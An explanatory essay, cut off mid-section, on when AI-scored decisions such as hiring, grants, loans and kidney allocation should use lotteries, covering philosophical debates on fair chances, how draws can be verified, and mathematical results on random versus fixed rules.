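# Randomizing AI-Driven Decisions and Publicly Verifying the Draw

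## What it means to randomize a decision

Randomizing a decision means giving each option a set probability and then choosing one by a draw. Courts choose jurors by lot, the United States gives out some immigration visas by lottery, and a tax office may audit a share of returns at random. Most such draws involve no artificial intelligence. AI is relevant because software now does much of the sorting that officials and managers used to do, and it usually follows a fixed rule, so the same scores always produce the same winners. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey et al., 2016), a law-review article, lists loan applications, tax audits, airport searches and visas among the decisions software already handles.

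In some of these settings, a draw may be fairer than the fixed rule or harder to game. The organisation must then run the draw honestly and give outsiders a way to confirm that it did. Older lotteries are good evidence on both points, because a draw works the same way whether an expert panel, a statute or a machine-learning model set the chances. AI changes where the chances come from and how many people a single set of scores can affect.

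### Where a draw can enter

An AI-driven decision has three steps. First, a model uses what the organisation knows about a person, case or transaction to compute a score, such as the estimated probability that a job seeker will still be out of work in a year. A rule then turns the scores into picks or into probabilities of being picked. Finally, the decision takes effect, for example when someone gets an interview or an inspector visits.

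The usual rule for turning scores into decisions is a cut-off. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, describe employers who rank applicants by score and interview the top of the list, and hospitals that triage patients by predicted survival. A draw most naturally enters at this step, after the scoring. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, formalize such a draw for research grants. Their rule uses reviewers' scores to give each proposal a probability between 0 and 1, with the probabilities adding up to the number of grants, and a sampling procedure then draws exactly that many proposals. The ordinary top-score rule is the extreme case in which every probability is 0 or 1. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) makes the same point about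 cut-offs, which can themselves be drawn at random. A fixed cut-off is the case in which a single value has all the probability.

The chances can also come from the scoring step. Jain and colleagues train many versions of a model on different samples of the same data. Anyone every version selects gets a place outright, and the rest enter a draw in which their chances rise with the share of versions that selected them.

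Organisations use draws like these for three purposes. The most familiar is sharing out a scarce good, such as a kidney, a visa or an interview slot. The second is deciding whom to inspect. Inspection burdens the person picked, and the benefit comes from everyone else's uncertainty about being picked. Kroll and colleagues point out that a tax cheat who faces random audits can lower the risk of detection but never remove it. The third is choosing people for a task. Stern, Simplicio and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization and Fair Judgment in Law and Science*, explain that many democracies assign judges to cases at random because, if litigants could influence the choice, the richer and better-connected side would steer its case to a sympathetic judge. Similarly, some computer-science conferences add randomness to the software that matches reviewers with papers, which limits the chance that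 a reviewer colluding with an author gets that author's paper.

Some decisions fit none of the three uses. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal verdicts, because a court must judge each defendant on the facts and has no scarce good to divide among them.

### Four applicants and one place

Suppose a model scores four applicants for one place on a training course. The score estimates the probability that the applicant will finish, and the four get 0.52, 0.50, 0.48 and 0.10. Four rules give them these chances:

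| Rule | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.10 | Expected score of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top score wins | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.52 |
| Equal lottery | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.40 |
| Weighted lottery | 32.5% | 31.25% | 30% | 6.25% | about 0.48 |
| Equal draw among the closest three | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% | 0.50 |

The expected score is the average over many repeats of the draw, calculated by multiplying each applicant's score by their chance of being selected and summing the results. An equal lottery gives every eligible applicant the same chance and doesn't use the model. It lowers the expected score by 0.12 compared with the top-score rule, and nearly all of that loss comes from the applicant who scored 0.10.

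In a weighted lottery, a higher score gives a higher chance of winning. The simplest version divides each score by the total, here 1.60, so the leader's chance is 0.52 ÷ 1.60, or 32.5%. When there is more than one place to fill, Jain and colleagues remove each winner and divide the remaining scores by their new total. If the leader took the first of two places, the others' chances in the second round would be about 46%, 44% and 9%.

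This method needs scores with meaningful ratios. Adding 1 to every score preserves the order and the gaps but raises the last applicant's chance from 6.25% to almost 20%. Unlike a model's estimated probability, a reviewer's mark out of six has no natural zero, so a funder that weights a lottery by such marks is also making a choice about the scale.

A partial lottery selects clear winners and rejects clear losers by score, and draws lots only among the close cases, as in the last row of the table. Jain and colleagues motivate it with pairs of kidney patients. When the survival probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, giving the second patient no chance seems harsh, but when they are 0.99 and 0.01, choosing the second patient would be very hard to defend. Among the course applicants, a partial lottery lowers the expected score by only 0.02, and that is a real loss only if the model is accurate enough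 to distinguish 0.52 from 0.48.

Someone still has to decide which cases are close. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) describes the Swiss National Science Foundation's method. The foundation gives each grant proposal a range of plausible quality around its score and sets a provisional funding line at the score of the last proposal the budget would cover. It funds proposals whose whole range lies above the line, rejects those whose whole range lies below it, and chooses among the rest by a draw with equal chances. For the four applicants, the line is 0.52. If each range extends 0.05 either way, three of them enter the draw. If it extends 0.03, the applicant who scored 0.48 is excluded, and their chance falls from one in three to zero.

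In their later paper, Goldberg and colleagues object to jumps of this kind. In their illustration, raising a single review by one point lifts a proposal's chance from zero to one in three. Under their alternative, the chance rises in a straight line with the score, stopping at 0 and at 1. In their example with four candidates and two places, the chances are 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. If each extra 0.01 of score added five percentage points, the course applicants would have chances of roughly 43%, 33%, 23% and 0, and the expected winning score would be just above 0.50.

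A rule can be judged ex ante, by people's chances before the draw, or ex post, by the results after it. The equal lottery treats the four applicants identically ex ante, but ex post one has the place and three have nothing, just as under the top-score rule. The usual defence of lotteries is ex ante. *Mechanism Design and Blockchains* (2020), for example, calls random allocation fair in this sense when a good must go to one of several otherwise equal people and money cannot compensate the losers. Philosophers dispute whether a mere chance of getting a good can answer a person's claim to it, meaning a reason they are owed it as a matter of fairness. A rule can also fail ex post. Goldberg and colleagues require that whenever a clearly weaker candidate wins, any clearly stronger one must win too. The equal lottery breaks this condition one time in four, when the applicant on 0.10 gets the place,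 while the draw among the closest three never breaks it.

### Deliberate draws and accidental variation

AI systems already vary in unplanned ways, which is different from deliberately randomizing a decision. Language models write by sampling: they pick each next word at random from a weighted list. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) ran the same 572 CVs through two OpenAI models seven times with the same instructions, and compared each run's top five with the five CVs that scored best on average. On average, a run with GPT-6.1 Sol missed 18.3% of that reference shortlist, and one with GPT-6 Luna missed 29.6%, or about one and a half names in five. Ties at the cut-off explain part of this variation. Two compact "decision models", which return probabilities for preset answers and write no text, missed only 2.9% and 0%. Turning the sampling down does not fully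 remove the variation in language models, since *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) notes that repeated calls can differ even under settings meant to be deterministic.

Retraining a model can also change how it ranks people. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, built two admissions models for a selective American university, using the same method on slightly different past data. The models were about equally accurate, yet they put over 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. The researchers then randomized which model's score admissions officers saw for each of 19,545 applications, and showing the more favourable score made almost no difference to who got in. This is reassuring about these officers, who treated the score as one input among many, but not about systems where software applies a cut-off without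 human review. Similarly accurate models don't always disagree this much. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied a tool for predicting reoffending and found that such models agreed far more than in the theoretical worst case.

Human decision-makers also vary. In the San Francisco immigration court, the most lenient judge denied 1.3% of asylum claims and the strictest denied 91.6%, according to TRAC's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024). These differences may partly reflect different caseloads. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by matching similar bail cases in Harris County, Texas. When the same magistrate ruled on similar cases, the rulings matched 76% of the time. When different magistrates did, the rulings matched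 only about 55% of the time, which is close to a coin toss. The researchers had first excluded rulings that no simple model of a magistrate could predict, many of which depended on facts missing from the court data, so gaps in the records probably don't fully explain the disagreement.

None of this amounts to a lottery. Nobody set the chances, so nobody can say whether the applicant who scored 0.48 had a 30% chance or a 3% one. The variation may also happen only once, when a developer picks one of several equally good models and that model then scores everyone. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) likens this choice to a coin flip. If many employers buy the same model, the same unlucky person may be rejected by all of them, a pattern known as systemic exclusion. Jain and colleagues reject human inconsistency as a substitute for a lottery because it is uneven, and social bias often concentrates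 the bad outcomes on people from marginalised groups.

### What makes a draw sound, and what outsiders can check

A deliberate draw may need three properties: correct probabilities, independence between decisions, and unpredictability.

A draw has correct probabilities if each outcome comes up as often as the rule states. The stated chances can be unequal. *A Fair, Traceable, Auditable and Participatory Randomization Tool for Legal Systems* (2020), which covers the selection of jurors and judges, requires only that each candidate's probability be fixed beforehand. Stern and colleagues extend the requirement to every group of outcomes, which is stricter. Suppose four people compete for two places and each should have a 50% chance. One coin toss could give both places to Ann and Ben or both to Carla and Dev. Each person's chance would be correct, but Ann could never win alongside Carla.

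Decisions are independent when the result of one draw carries no information about the result of another. Someone who applies to three employers that each offer a 25% chance has a 42% risk of three rejections if the draws are independent. If all three employers use the same random numbers and the same ranking, the risk is 75%, and using lotteries does not reduce systemic exclusion. Full independence is impossible within a single draw for a fixed number of places, because one person's win lowers the chances of the others.

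A draw can have the right frequencies and still be useless because people can predict it. A customs post that searches every tenth lorry searches exactly 10% of them, but drivers who count the lorries can tell which ones will be searched. It matters just as much that insiders can't predict the draw. Kroll and colleagues observe that an operator who can foresee a lottery's outcome can put favoured candidates into the winning slots before it runs.

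They also raise a doubt that publishing the rule cannot settle. A person whom an official pulls aside for a search may still ask, "Was I really chosen by the rule", or did someone single me out? The result hardly helps answer this. In the weighted lottery above, the applicant on 0.10 wins one time in sixteen, so a win is unlikely but consistent with both an honest draw and a crooked one.

An outsider therefore needs to check the list of candidates, their probabilities, the draw, and whether the organisation carried out the result. A dishonest organiser could tamper with any of these. The organiser of the training course could leave the applicant on 0.50 off the list, raise a favourite's score before the software computes the chances, or reject the winner after the draw and offer the place to somebody else.

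A subtler fraud is repeated drawing, in which the organiser runs the draw several times in secret and publishes only the preferred result. Stern and colleagues picture an organiser who records a ball-and-urn ceremony for later broadcast, filming it twice and releasing the better take. A computer makes this far easier because software can run thousands or millions of draws in minutes. In an equal lottery among four people, an organiser who can secretly draw up to ten times has about a 94% chance of getting the favourite to win. The main defence is to compute the whole draw from one random value, the seed, that the organiser can neither choose nor predict. Even then, the seed does not verify the list, the scores or the final offer, and a tax office or a border agency may have good reasons to keep some of those private.

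The evidence on randomized decisions comes in very different kinds. Philosophical arguments can address what people are owed when a lottery decides, and mathematics can prove when a random rule beats a fixed one, provided its assumptions hold. Simulations and hiring records give the size of the trade-offs, though usually based on a particular model of merit. Lotteries already in use show that institutions can run them, and field experiments measure how people respond to random inspections and assignments. Laboratory tests show whether language models can draw fairly when asked. Failed draws are mostly single cases, but they expose weak points that theory tends to miss. Cryptographic methods can fix some of those weak points, but they don't show whether the rule was a good one.

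## Philosophical arguments for and against deciding by lot

Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and neither has a better case for it than the other. Many people think the hospital should toss a coin rather than simply pick, even though only one patient gets the kidney either way. Philosophers disagree about what the coin adds, and the answer affects what kind of draw, if any, an organisation should hold. The older arguments concern doctors, commanders and parents, not software. They apply to automated decisions only to the extent that a model's score measures what those arguments are about.

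### Diamond's coin toss

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi derived a form of utilitarianism from three assumptions, which Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, sets out. Individuals choose among risky options by expected utility, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. Social welfare rises with individuals' expected utilities. And society, too, ranks risky options by expected utility. Peter Diamond attacked the third assumption in a two-page comment in 1967. His argument runs like this:

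1. Giving the kidney to Ann and giving it to Ben are equally good for society. Call the value of each *w*.
2. If society ranks options by expected utility, a draw that Ann wins with probability *p* has the value *pw* + (1 − *p*)*w*, which equals *w* whatever *p* is.
3. So a fair coin, a coin loaded 90 to 10 in Ann's favour, and handing Ann the kidney are all equally good.
4. But the fair coin is better, because it is fair.
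5. Therefore society should not rank options by expected utility in this way.

The second and third lines are arithmetic, so the argument depends on the fourth. Someone who thinks only outcomes matter will deny it, because Ben is as badly off if he loses the toss as he would be if the surgeon had picked Ann. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) call this view arguable but decline to rely on it, because many theorists think chances matter for fairness.

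Defenders of the coin toss also have to explain why one toss is enough. Once the coin has landed for Ann, the surgeon still has the same two options, so if tossing is better than choosing, it seems the surgeon should toss again. The natural answer is that Ben has already had his chance, and a second toss would take away something Ann has won. If so, the history of a decision matters as well as its result, and secretly repeating a draw wrongs the winner as well as breaching procedure, because it cancels their win.

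Expected utility theory can accommodate Diamond's case if fairness counts as part of the outcome. "Ann gets the kidney after a fair toss" and "Ann gets it because the surgeon likes her" are then different outcomes with different values. The philosopher John Broome takes roughly this approach, and Piller describes Broome's overall view as weighing fairness against other goods. The approach requires an account of what fairness is. Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, had already argued that a utilitarian approach could not settle when fairness requires a draw.

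### Equal claims and equal chances

Broome's own account, in *Fairness* (1990), is that a reason to give someone a good is a claim only if it is a duty owed to that person. One of his examples, which Brad Hooker discusses in a 2005 article also called *Fairness*, is a mission that will probably kill whoever goes. One soldier has special talents that make success more likely. That is a reason to send her, but it doesn't weaken her claim to stay behind, which is as strong as anyone else's. Fairness therefore favours an equal lottery, although Broome allows that the importance of the mission may override fairness.

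Fairness in this sense is purely comparative. It requires people to receive satisfaction in proportion to their claims, and it is silent on how much they receive in total. If the hospital throws the kidney away, it has treated the two patients with perfect fairness, and it has also done something dreadful. Broome's case for a draw follows from this:

1. Fairness requires equal satisfaction of equal claims.
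2. One kidney can satisfy two claims equally only if nobody gets it, and the waste would be worse than the unfairness.
3. Equal chances treat the two claims equally in one respect, while simply choosing treats them equally in none.
4. So if someone must get the kidney, an equal lottery is fairer than simply choosing.

Broome calls the patient's chance "a sort of surrogate satisfaction", and this phrase has drawn most of the criticism. In *The Luck of the Draw*, the political theorist Peter Stone (2011) objects that a chance is no substitute for a kidney. If chances compensated for going without one, the losers should get bigger chances than the winners, which no draw can arrange.

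Piller thinks Stone has misread the argument. He argues that the surrogate partly satisfies the requirement of fairness but does nothing for the patient's claim to the kidney. People can be treated equally in their odds as well as in the final allocation. This reading rescues the third premise but makes the result more modest, because the loser's claim remains completely unmet. Jain and colleagues, who apply Broome's theory to machine learning, take the more generous reading and call a chance the next best thing to receiving the good. If Piller is right, an organisation shouldn't tell rejected applicants that the draw gave them part of what it owed them.

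Philosophers also disagree about how much weight this kind of fairness should have. Broome thinks it can sometimes outweigh fairness in the outcome. Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, argues that it should count only after fairness in the outcome has been fully taken into account, so a draw would serve as a tie-breaker. Broome also thinks other values can outweigh it. In *Kamm on fairness* (1998), he considers a rescuer who can save either one person or five. He holds that tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but that the rescuer should save the five without tossing one.

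### From equal claims to weighted lotteries

Real claims are seldom exactly equal, and a model that scores people to several decimal places will rarely produce a tie. When claims are unequal, Broome proposes a weighted lottery, with chances proportional to the strength of the claims. His main argument, from continuity, is that if fairness gives two people equal chances when their claims are equal, it is implausible that one of them should get no chance when their claim is slightly weaker.

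Hedden and Raghavan reply that Broome asserts this without argument. Perhaps fairness requires giving the good to whoever has the strongest claim. The charge is slightly too harsh, because Piller points to a further argument in Broome's 1984 article: if a draw were fair only between exactly equal claims, the smallest difference in strength would outweigh the fairness a draw brings, and fairness is too important for that. Piller finds this convincing but admits that it begs the question against an opponent who sees nothing fair in a draw between unequal claims.

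Even if the continuity argument succeeds, it supports less than Broome wants, because it concerns people just below equality, and an equal draw among the close cases would give them a chance too. It does not show that the course applicant who scored 0.10 should have a 6.25% chance against rivals at around 0.50. Proportional shares are easier to defend when the good is divisible. Hooker agrees that if Joe owes Jack £400 and Jill £800 but has only £600, he should pay Jack £200 and Jill £400. He denies that this reasoning extends to goods like jobs, where people hope the most deserving candidate gets the whole thing.

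Hooker's best-known objection to the view that fairness is proportional satisfaction is a counterexample. You need a medicine to save your life, and I need it to save my little finger. If a life is perhaps a thousand times more important than a finger, the view implies that fairness requires a draw in which I have about one chance in a thousand of taking the medicine while you die. Hooker thinks fairness requires no such draw, so he rejects the view. He says the same about desert. If you are four times as deserving as I am, he thinks you should get the prize without an 80–20 draw. He does accept equal lotteries for equal claims, but on the simpler ground that equal chances are the best substitute when equal shares are impossible or would sacrifice too much.

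Piller thinks the finger case confuses fairness with the size of the benefit, so he replaces it with a case in which two colleagues finish a job early and one of them can go home. If one did nine times as much of the work, Piller agrees that it would be seriously unfair if a draw let the other go home. If one did only slightly more, a weighted draw seems to him a good way to decide. He argues that Broome can accept both judgements, because a rule can be unfair either by denying a claimant a chance that matches the claim or by letting a weaker claim win.

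He gives no formula for comparing the two, but a crude one shows how the balance shifts. Suppose the claims stand at 51 to 49. Refusing a draw denies the weaker claimant a 49% chance, while holding one brings a 49% risk of a 2-point error, or about 1 point on average. At 90 to 10, refusing a draw denies a 10% chance, while holding one brings a 10% risk of an 80-point error, or 8 points on average. The ratio of lost chance to average error falls from about 50 to 1 to 5 to 4. Anyone who gives a point of average error one and a half times the weight of a percentage point of lost chance would therefore draw lots in the first case but not the second.

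This fits Broome's summary, which recommends lotteries when claims are "equal or roughly equal". On this reading, Broome and Hooker differ only over near ties, and a partial lottery is closer to Broome's view than a weighted lottery over everybody.

Jain and colleagues first formalize the wider version, calling an allocation "Broome-fair" if a stronger claim always gets a higher chance and every claim above zero gets some chance. The top-score rule breaks both conditions and an equal lottery breaks the first. They then relax the definition, partly in response to Hooker, so that it covers only some of the places and some of the claimants. Both versions fix the order of the chances but not their size, which leaves most of the choice to the designer. For the four course applicants, chances of 28%, 26%, 24% and 22% would be Broome-fair, and so would 97%, 1.5%, 1% and 0.5%.

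The designer must also decide whether the score measures a claim at all. Jain and colleagues use survival probabilities to illustrate claims to a kidney, but Broome would probably object. In another of his examples, a treatment would give each of two patients twenty more years, and one of them would live those years with a disability. He thinks it unfair to prefer the other patient on the ground that able-bodied years bring a greater benefit. A prediction of benefit, like the soldier's talent, may be a good reason for a choice without being a claim. If so, a lottery weighted by the prediction is not the lottery Broome defended.

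### Shutting out bad reasons

In *Three Arguments for Lotteries*, Stone (2010) defends lotteries on a different ground, which doesn't require chances to have any value. He examines three common reasons for drawing lots: the other considerations don't settle the matter, the draw is fair, or it improves people's incentives. He argues that all three come down to one property, the "sanitizing effect": a draw selects without using any reasons. When several people have equally strong claims, no good reasons remain for choosing between them, so a draw keeps out the bad reasons, such as liking, prejudice or a bribe, that would otherwise tip a human choice.

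A draw keeps out good reasons as well as bad ones, so Stone recommends one only where the bad reasons it blocks outweigh the good ones. In his book, he also requires an allocator to satisfy stronger claims before weaker ones, which rules out weighted lotteries. He would hold a draw only among people whose claims are equally strong.

The book's reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* finds a gap in this account. Stone requires the allocator both to exclude bad reasons and to give each tied claimant the same probability, but Matt Cavanagh has argued that one requirement can be met without the other. For example, a bent coin excludes favouritism as well as a fair coin does if nobody knows which way it is bent, but one side has better odds. If the only aim is to exclude bad reasons, the bent coin is good enough. Anyone who objects to it thinks equal chances matter for their own sake, and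 so needs a theory like Broome's.

A scoring formula excludes only some of the bad reasons that Stone wants a lottery to keep out. It stops an official from favouring a friend, but bad reasons can still enter through the data or the choice of what to predict, and the formula then applies them to everyone. If two scores differ by less than the model's margin of error, the gap is hardly a good reason to prefer one person, and a bad reason could have produced it. An equal draw among the close cases removes that influence, while a weighted draw keeps some of it because the same scores set the odds. Stone's argument therefore favours equal chances within the close group, whereas Broome's favours unequal ones.

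Stone (2009), in *Lotteries, Justice and Probability*, adds that justice in allocation includes fairness of treatment, which can be seen only in the allocator's intentions, not in the final allocation. Someone who knows only who won therefore can't tell whether the allocator treated the losers fairly.

### One arbitrary rule across a whole sector

Arguments about kidneys assume one decision-maker with one good. Software changes this, because thousands of employers or lenders can adopt the same way of choosing. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, first ask whether an arbitrary decision wrongs the person it goes against. They consider several meanings of "arbitrary" and settle on a method that serves the decision-maker's own aims badly. In one of their examples, a hiring tool rejects graduates of Williams College because the few in its training data happened to do poorly.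 Their argument about a single firm is this:

1. An applicant who complains that such a rejection was arbitrary is complaining that the firm pursued its own aims inefficiently.
2. Firms have no general duty to applicants to pursue their own aims efficiently.
3. So an arbitrary rejection does not, by itself, wrong the applicant.

They apply the same reasoning to the demand to treat like cases alike. Two applicants are alike only relative to some purpose, so treating them differently again means the tool serves its purpose badly. A rejection can still wrong someone for other reasons, such as when the firm discriminated by race or broke a promise about its criteria.

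The conclusion changes when one tool, or several tools trained on the same data, screens applicants for a whole sector, because the Williams graduate can no longer apply to another firm instead. Exclusion from most jobs or most credit is a serious harm, and whoever causes it needs a justification. There is none for using an arbitrary tool. Even the justification for using an accurate tool may not be enough, since it may only be that the tool makes money for the firm. Creel and Hellman therefore care more about breaking up the uniformity than removing the arbitrariness.

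Their remedy is to keep several good models and pick one at random for each decision. Suppose ten of 1,000 applicants are qualified. One model finds all of them except Juan, and another finds all except Alice. If every firm uses the first model, Juan never gets an interview. If each of five firms picks between the two models with its own coin toss, the chance that all five overlook him is 1 in 32, and the same is true for Alice. Each firm still makes one error.

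The pattern they fear does occur. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) found that, among people who applied to ten positions, hiring algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would predict. The moral premise needs more support. Creel and Hellman note that broad exclusion would be objectionable under theories of freedom, capability and equality, but they leave the full argument for another work. It's also unclear who has the duty to randomize, since no single firm wrongs the applicant or can end the exclusion. Hedden and Raghavan describe a later manuscript in which Creel offers a basis for the duty: people shut out of a sector could reasonably reject the system if a feasible, cheap alternative would reduce exclusion without merely moving it onto others. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this condition holds, because with a fixed number of jobs the same number of people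 miss out.

### Uncertain scores

Jain and colleagues also argue that a draw is fairer than a top-score rule because estimates of people's claims are uncertain, and that the odds in the draw should reflect this uncertainty. A model estimates the strength of a person's claim from other people's records, which may not contain enough information to tell people apart. In one census dataset that researchers use to predict income, 95% of people have the same recorded features as someone in the opposite income class. Errors can be larger for people unlike those in the data. A top-score rule treats the estimates as certain, so it repeatedly denies the same people whose claims the model has underestimated.

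Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a lottery. If the best estimates of two people's claims are 0.52 and 0.50, picking the person with the higher estimate still gives a better chance of satisfying the stronger claim, however shaky the numbers are. A draw spreads the errors across more people but doesn't reduce them. Preferring a draw requires a further premise, either that people with a plausible claim should have a chance, which is Broome's premise, or that repeated errors against the same person are worse than scattered ones, which is close to Creel and Hellman's. The second premise doesn't apply to a one-off decision. Piller notes that Broome never meant lotteries as a remedy for ignorance, because he thought a perfectly informed expert would use them too.

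Uncertainty does weaken one objection to a draw, though. Jain and colleagues point out that the benefit the organisation seems to give up may never have existed. This helps someone who already sees a reason to draw lots but worries about losing that benefit.

### Whether the rejected ever had a chance

Hedden and Raghavan dispute the premise that shared algorithms take away people's chances. In the manuscript they discuss, Creel counts an applicant as having had a chance only if the score guarantees that a human will look at the application. Hedden and Raghavan respond with the example of a sports team that misses the playoffs. The team has no chance of the title once the playoffs begin, but it would be absurd to say that it had none when the season started. Similarly, they say, an applicant had an opportunity while preparing the application, whatever the software did later.

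The comparison works best when effort can change the score, as it can in a season of matches. It works badly for the Williams graduate, whose degree already decides the result. Hedden and Raghavan add that nobody knows beforehand who will fail the screening, so everyone starts with some chance, given what people know. But an applicant would have that kind of chance even if the manager had secretly promised the job to a nephew.

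They also doubt that getting past the screening software helps much unless it leads to a job, though they concede that an interview provides practice and perhaps confidence, and that some people might value human attention for its own sake. They do not think a shared algorithm must shut out the same people year after year, because any decent one would respond to new credentials and recent work.

In their most precise reply, they accept Broome's theory. If fairness requires chances of 90% and 10% for two candidates, always hiring the stronger one gives them 100% and 0%, so each candidate's chance is 10 percentage points from the fair one. With a coin toss, each is 40 points away. A rule that gives someone no chance can therefore be fairer than one that gives everyone a chance.

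Hedden and Raghavan's arithmetic is right, but it has less force against a deliberate draw, because they defend a single shared algorithm against a mixture of different ones, and nobody sets the chances that such a mixture produces. A weighted lottery could set the chances at exactly 90% and 10%, if someone knew how strong each candidate's claim was. If the fair chances were 51% and 49%, always hiring the stronger candidate would leave each candidate's chance 49 points from the fair one, while a coin toss would leave it only 1 point away. By Hedden and Raghavan's own measure, an even draw does well only when the claims are close.

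### Decisions that should not go to a draw

Supporters of lotteries also oppose using them for some decisions, and criminal justice is the clearest example. Jain and colleagues exclude verdicts because each defendant has procedural rights rather than a comparative claim, so a random verdict would be unfair even if the odds were equal. They repeat this warning in their impact statement because they worry about misuse. Creel and Hellman see no general right against arbitrary decisions, but they make an exception here because defendants have other rights that make arbitrariness matter.

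Piller's example of a lecturer who marks essays by throwing dice helps explain the exception. Every student gets the same treatment, so the marking is perfectly fair in Broome's sense, but the students can still complain because the lecturer owes each of them a mark based on their work. A verdict is similar. Broome's case for a draw assumes that satisfying one claim means denying another. A court can give one defendant an accurate verdict without taking anything from the next, so it has no reason to settle for equal chances.

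Some decisions that look like allocations are closer to verdicts by the same test. Broome's argument gives a bank no reason to draw lots if it has enough money to lend to every sound applicant. Creel and Hellman's argument still might, because it depends on how many lenders turn the same person away, not on scarcity. An employer that has advertised its criteria is a harder case, because applicants may have spent time, or even earned a degree, to meet them. Creel and Hellman are unsure whether that obliges the employer to follow the criteria.

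Courts do assign judges by lottery, which is compatible with the rule against random verdicts only if the judges would decide alike. TRAC's asylum figures for San Francisco suggest that they may not. To the extent that different caseloads don't explain the differences in the judges' denial rates there, an asylum seeker's result depends on the draw, when it should depend on the facts of the claim. The fault lies in the differences between the judges, since assigning cases another way would leave those differences in place and let the better-connected side choose the judge.

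## Mathematical results on when a random rule beats a fixed one

An organisation that sees no moral value in chances may still have a reason to draw lots, because in some situations a random rule gets better results than any fixed rule can. A short proof shows that a draw never helps under certain assumptions, and each of these situations violates one of them.

### Why a draw usually gains nothing

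Suppose one decision-maker chooses among several options, can put a probability on every relevant state of the world, and wants the highest expected value. The state of the world does not depend on the choice. The philosopher Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, sets out the standard argument, which runs like this:

1. A random rule picks option 1 with probability *r*₁, option 2 with probability *r*₂, and so on, and these probabilities add up to 1.
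2. Let *V*₁ be the expected value of always picking option 1, and so on. The random rule's expected value is then *r*₁*V*₁ + *r*₂*V*₂ + … + *r*ₙ*V*ₙ.
3. That sum is a weighted average, and an average is never larger than the largest number in it.
4. So a fixed rule that always picks the best option does at least as well as the random rule.

For example, always taking the top scorer among the four course applicants gave an expected score of 0.52, and every lottery gave less because it averaged 0.52 with lower numbers. Likewise, drawing a cut-off at random gives the average of the fixed cut-offs' results, and at least one fixed cut-off must do as well as that average or better. A draw can match the best fixed rule only if it chooses among options that tie for best.

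Diamond defends the coin toss by rejecting step 2, because he holds that a fair draw has a value that neither outcome has. The exceptions below do not assume this.

### Equal error rates for different groups

Step 4 assumes the decision-maker is allowed to use the best fixed rule. But a fairness constraint can forbid every useful fixed rule and still allow a random mixture of them.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, study a constraint they call equalized odds. For a lender, it means that among people who would repay, the share who get a loan must be the same in every group. The same must hold among people who would default.

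Take an invented tool that labels each applicant "approve" or "reject". It makes the right call 70% of the time in both groups if half of each group would repay, but it makes different mistakes in each. The lender has four fixed rules for each group, and the last row of the table adds a draw:

| Lender's rule | Group A repayers approved | Group A defaulters approved | Group B repayers approved | Group B defaulters approved |
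|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve nobody | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Follow the tool | 75% | 35% | 50% | 10% |
| Do the opposite | 25% | 65% | 50% | 90% |
| Approve everybody | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Follow the tool, then draw | 60% | 28% | 60% | 28% |

The lender may use a different fixed rule for each group, but only approving everybody or approving nobody gives both groups the same pair of rates, and either rule is right half the time. A random draw can also equalize the rates. In group A, the lender rejects a random fifth of the people the tool approved, which lowers the rates from 75% to 60% and from 35% to 28%. In group B, it approves a random fifth of the people the tool rejected, which raises the rates from 50% to 60% and from 10% to 28%. With the draw, the lender satisfies the constraint and is right 66% of the time.

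Hardt and his co-authors prove more generally that if the two rates are plotted as a point, a draw among the four fixed rules can reach every point inside the shape with those rules as its corners, and no point outside it. The best permitted mixture is then the solution to a small linear programme with four unknown probabilities.

Randomly rejecting a fifth of approved applicants looks harsh because it ignores how strong each application was. The harshness comes from the crude tool. When a model gives a fine-grained score, the lender can hold a partial lottery among only the people whose scores fall between two cut-offs. Here the partial lottery follows from a statistical constraint, without any premise about claims.

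The case for the draw also depends on how strict the constraint is. Hardt and colleagues define a weaker one, equal opportunity, which equalizes approval rates only among people who would repay. With a fine-grained score, the lender can satisfy it without a draw by moving each group's cut-off. A perfect predictor needs no draw under either constraint. The lender loses the four points of accuracy above because its predictions are poor. The researchers count it as an advantage that this loss falls on the lender, who can reduce it by collecting better data.

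### Learning from the people selected

A lender finds out whether someone repays only after making the loan, and an employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have performed. An organisation that always picks the top score can therefore keep undervaluing one kind of applicant, because it never collects the evidence it needs to correct the mistake.

In a simple example, an employer knows that 60% of recruits from the usual colleges succeed. For a new college the rate is either 80% or 20%, and the employer thinks both equally likely, so the average is 50%. The usual college is the better choice for a single vacancy, but an employer filling ten vacancies one after another can do better by trying one recruit from the new college, staying with it if that recruit succeeds and otherwise returning to the usual college. After a success, the chance that the new college's rate is 80% rises from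 50% to 80%, and the expected success rate of its next recruit rises to 68%. This plan yields about 6.26 successes on average, compared with 6 from using only the usual college. It has the higher average whenever there are at least four vacancies.

The employer in this plan tries the new college on purpose, without a draw, and the baseline result still holds once "option" means a whole sequence of choices. Icard makes the same point about a diner deciding whether to try new dishes. A diner who could foresee every possible sequence of meals, with its probability, would choose the best plan. Randomness becomes useful when nobody can do that calculation. Finding the exact best plan is computationally intractable for large problems, and the planner may have no sensible starting probabilities. A simple substitute is to choose each option with a probability that rises with its expected value. This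 method favours what has worked and will eventually try everything.

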